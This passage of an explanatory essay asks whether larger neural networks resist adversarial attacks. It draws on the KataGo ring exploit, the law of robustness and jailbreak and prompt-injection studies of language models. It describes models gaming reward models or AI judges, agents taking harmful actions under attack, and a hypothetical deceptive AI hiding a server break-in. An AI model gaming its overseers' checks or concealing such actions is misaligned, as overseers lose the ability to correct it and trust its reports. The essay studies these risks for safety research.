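KataGo's networks are tiny by current standards. Gwern estimated that a typical Go or chess network has about 100 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Such networks might be about a thousand times too small to be free of most exploits, an estimate that relies on a theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021).

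The theorem concerns how sharply a network's output has to change when its input changes a little. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest such change per unit of distance between two inputs, so a network with a low L cannot give very different answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose that a network with p parameters learns from n examples, each described by d numbers, and fits them so closely that it has partly memorised the random noise in their labels. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

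L ≥ √(nd / p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples at all, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional spaces that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. A given function with constant L therefore matches n random yes-or-no labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

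Bubeck and Sellke then applied the formula to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 14 million photographs of roughly 200,000 numbers each, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that the images vary in a couple of thousand ways, which makes n × d about 3 × 10¹⁰. Robust networks for ImageNet would then need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, and the ones people had trained had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

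Gwern took the upper figure, 10¹¹, assumed that Go is about as hard as ImageNet, and divided by 10⁸. By the formula, a network a thousand times too small has an L at least √1,000, or about 32, times higher than a large enough network could have. If this is right, every existing Go and chess program should have exploits, and they should become harder to find as networks grow, though they may never disappear. Gwern thought this could produce models that seem safe and superhuman but have a few rare exploits that are hard to discover and trivial to use.

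The theorem supports this only loosely. It gives the minimum size a network needs to be smooth, but a network that large can still have a high L. Smoothness is also a strange goal in Go, where a single stone can turn a won position into a lost one. KataGo often fails to react when one more enemy stone makes a ring's capture certain, so its trouble with rings is not only that it reacts too strongly to small changes.

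Mathematicians also disagree about how large a robust network must be. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, and notes that networks with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters can already fit ImageNet robustly. By that standard KataGo's network may be large enough, although fitting the training images robustly is easier than resisting attacks on new ones. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original law to examples that depend on one another, like successive positions in a game, and to networks with several outputs, like KataGo's. This makes the law somewhat more applicable to Go, but the paper does not address whether smoothness is what a Go program needs.

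### Do larger language models resist better?

Language models offer a more direct test of whether size protects against attacks, because they come in sizes that differ by factors of a thousand or more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attacks, also worked on this study. When the task was to classify film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack.

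Size helped more when the models also trained on attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn a defence, and the defence often carried over better to a new kind of attack. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker still gained, but the gain shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues think the defender might eventually have the advantage if that trend continues. These results partly support gwern's expectation, but somebody has to train the models for robustness.

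Comparisons of commercial models point the same way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a large public competition, found that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, despite being about ten times larger. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), attacks succeeded in 83.9% of tests on ten models, and the correlation between a model's size and the success rate was −0.12, not significantly different from zero. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, also not significant, and found that the model's family and training method mattered more. With so few models, such studies can rule out a strong benefit from scale but could easily miss a moderate one.

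A newer or more capable model can even do worse under attack. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that performed better as agents were more likely to take harmful actions under attack, perhaps partly because they were better at completing whatever they had started. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same attacks. The success rate was 2.72% against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

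These rates are far below those of the best Go adversaries, and developers have made some attacks much harder. For certain kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* also found that letting a model reason at length before answering made it considerably harder to mislead, much as extra search helped KataGo without making it safe. This evidence doesn't depend on Go, but it fits what happened there. General ability gives little protection by itself, while work aimed at known attacks increases the effort an attacker needs.

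### Good play without the rule

In the 2023 forum discussion where gwern gave the estimate, another commenter objected to treating the ring attack as a case of "adversarial examples" that showed nothing central about Go programs. The commenter argued that good play combines intuition and search with something like theorems. For example, a group with two eyes is alive, and when two groups are racing to capture each other, a group with 23 liberties beats one with 22. A person who knows the second theorem can see the result without reading out more than 40 moves. The commenter suspected that the programs had never learned such theorems and were "just good at faking it, most of the time".

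The theorem holds only if the groups share no liberties and neither has an eye. Strong programs judge many ordinary races correctly, so KataGo may well have learned to compare the two groups' liberties but to count them in a way that fails when a group forms a ring. For someone relying on the program, it matters little whether the fault is in the comparison or the counting. In ordinary games, a general rule and a shortcut that works on ordinary shapes give the same answers, so tests drawn from those games can't show which one a program uses. The same difficulty arises with any system whose developers judge it by its average score, including language models that do well in examinations. KataGo is an unusually clear example because the rule is simple enough for anyone to state and check.

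### Obvious, impossible or a curiosity

Adam Gleave recalled in the same discussion that, when he began the project, several people told him he was wasting his time. About half of them thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness in a superhuman Go program, while the other half thought one obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating it. Both groups were usually very confident. The proportions are uncertain, because Gleave did not run even an informal survey, which he regretted, and his team said elsewhere that most of the experts it asked expected the attack to fail. Still, his recollection suggests that the result surprised many well-informed people, even if it seemed predictable afterwards.

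Before the Go results, Gleave thought that exploits probably existed but had no idea how hard they would be to find. They might have been hard to find because an attacker had to beat the search as well as the network, and search would play perfectly if it could run forever. There was also evidence that more training data made image classifiers more robust. The Go results led him to expect less robustness from scale than he had before. The experiments mostly varied search and training, not network size, so they are only indirect evidence about scale. The later results from language models are better evidence for his revised view.

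One commenter called the result "a curiosity at best", attributing it to a specific type of neural network and expecting that new training would almost certainly remove it. Another replied that even if a quick repair worked and nobody ever found a second exploit, this might only mean that nobody had looked. Few people have a reason to look for weaknesses in Go programs, and the first exploit might never have been found if Gleave had not chosen to study this kind of failure for his doctorate. The second commenter doubted that the first would bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 against another weakness being found after 50 researcher-years of searching.

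The replier argued that the attackers had used Go, like image classifiers and simulated football before it, to illustrate a failure that may be inherent in deep learning. Many applications can tolerate such failures, but cybersecurity, the control of powerful AI and an economy full of malicious actors cannot. In the replier's view, anyone who expects enough training to remove the problem should therefore say which systems will be free of it and when, preferably as predictions that can be tested before AI becomes superintelligent. The replier thought many people in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks would never work against vastly superhuman Go programs.

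The sceptic answered that they had meant only this one weakness. Even that limited prediction has done poorly so far. A transformer network shared the weakness, and every repair the attackers tested up to 2024 failed against a newly trained adversary, though nobody has published such a test of the latest networks.

People who think all deep-learning systems have gross exploits also need to make predictions, because they can always answer a failed attack by asking for a longer one. A fair test needs a limit fixed in advance. If a current KataGo network held out against several new adversaries, each trained with half as much computing as KataGo, that would be real evidence that the problem can be fixed in Go.

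A participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had already described the two possibilities that such a test would distinguish. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with a bug or two that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that a new adversary always finds another exploit, however many the developers fix. The participant found the second possibility very worrying. The attacks up to 2024 fit the second possibility better, although almost all of them involved rings.

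### When an AI is the judge

Gleave's group worries most about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many proposals for controlling more advanced AI also use a helper AI to train or check the main one. If the helper has blind spots like KataGo's, the main system can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of doing the task well.

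Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a serious problem. When a model learns to exploit the reward model, people rate some of the resulting strange answers, and those ratings correct the error. The reward model only has to be accurate about the current model's answers until the next round of human feedback, not robust to every possible attack. On this view, if the reward model is exploitable, developers need more human ratings to reach the same result. Larger models seem to need fewer, and companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further. Greenblatt thought the same reasoning applied to more elaborate schemes, such as having AIs debate each other before a judge.

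Gleave largely agreed about ordinary training with human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the model would jump from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not dangerous. But he disagreed about how much the inefficiency might matter. The number of ratings needed could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, but might grow only linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction. To surpass people, a model would also have to learn new abilities through long training, and it might exploit the reward model faster than people could supply corrections. People also can't correct exploits in tasks that are too complex for them to evaluate.

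They also disagreed about what happens after a reward model is exploited. Greenblatt expected a benign failure that would appear early, make the system less useful and give companies a reason to fix it. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, could strengthen some part of the system that works against its developers' interests. Later training might remove that part or might make it harder to detect. Neither had direct evidence, and this seems to be the main source of their disagreement.

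The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go resemble the process Greenblatt and Gleave were arguing about, with the adversary as the model in training and KataGo as the judge. The repairs took far less computing than the attacks, which supports Greenblatt's view that developers can keep correcting errors as they appear. But after nine repairs KataGo still could not resist the next ring attack, which is the poor generalisation Gleave had in mind. Go is also easier to judge than most real tasks, because the final score always shows who won. People who rate a model's work on a problem they don't fully understand have no such check.

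A commenter pointed out that testers could exploit weaknesses in a deceptive AI to make it reveal what it was hiding, for example that it had already broken into a server. Gleave agreed but expected the opportunity to be brief, since an AI capable enough to be dangerous might soon be able to fix its own weaknesses.
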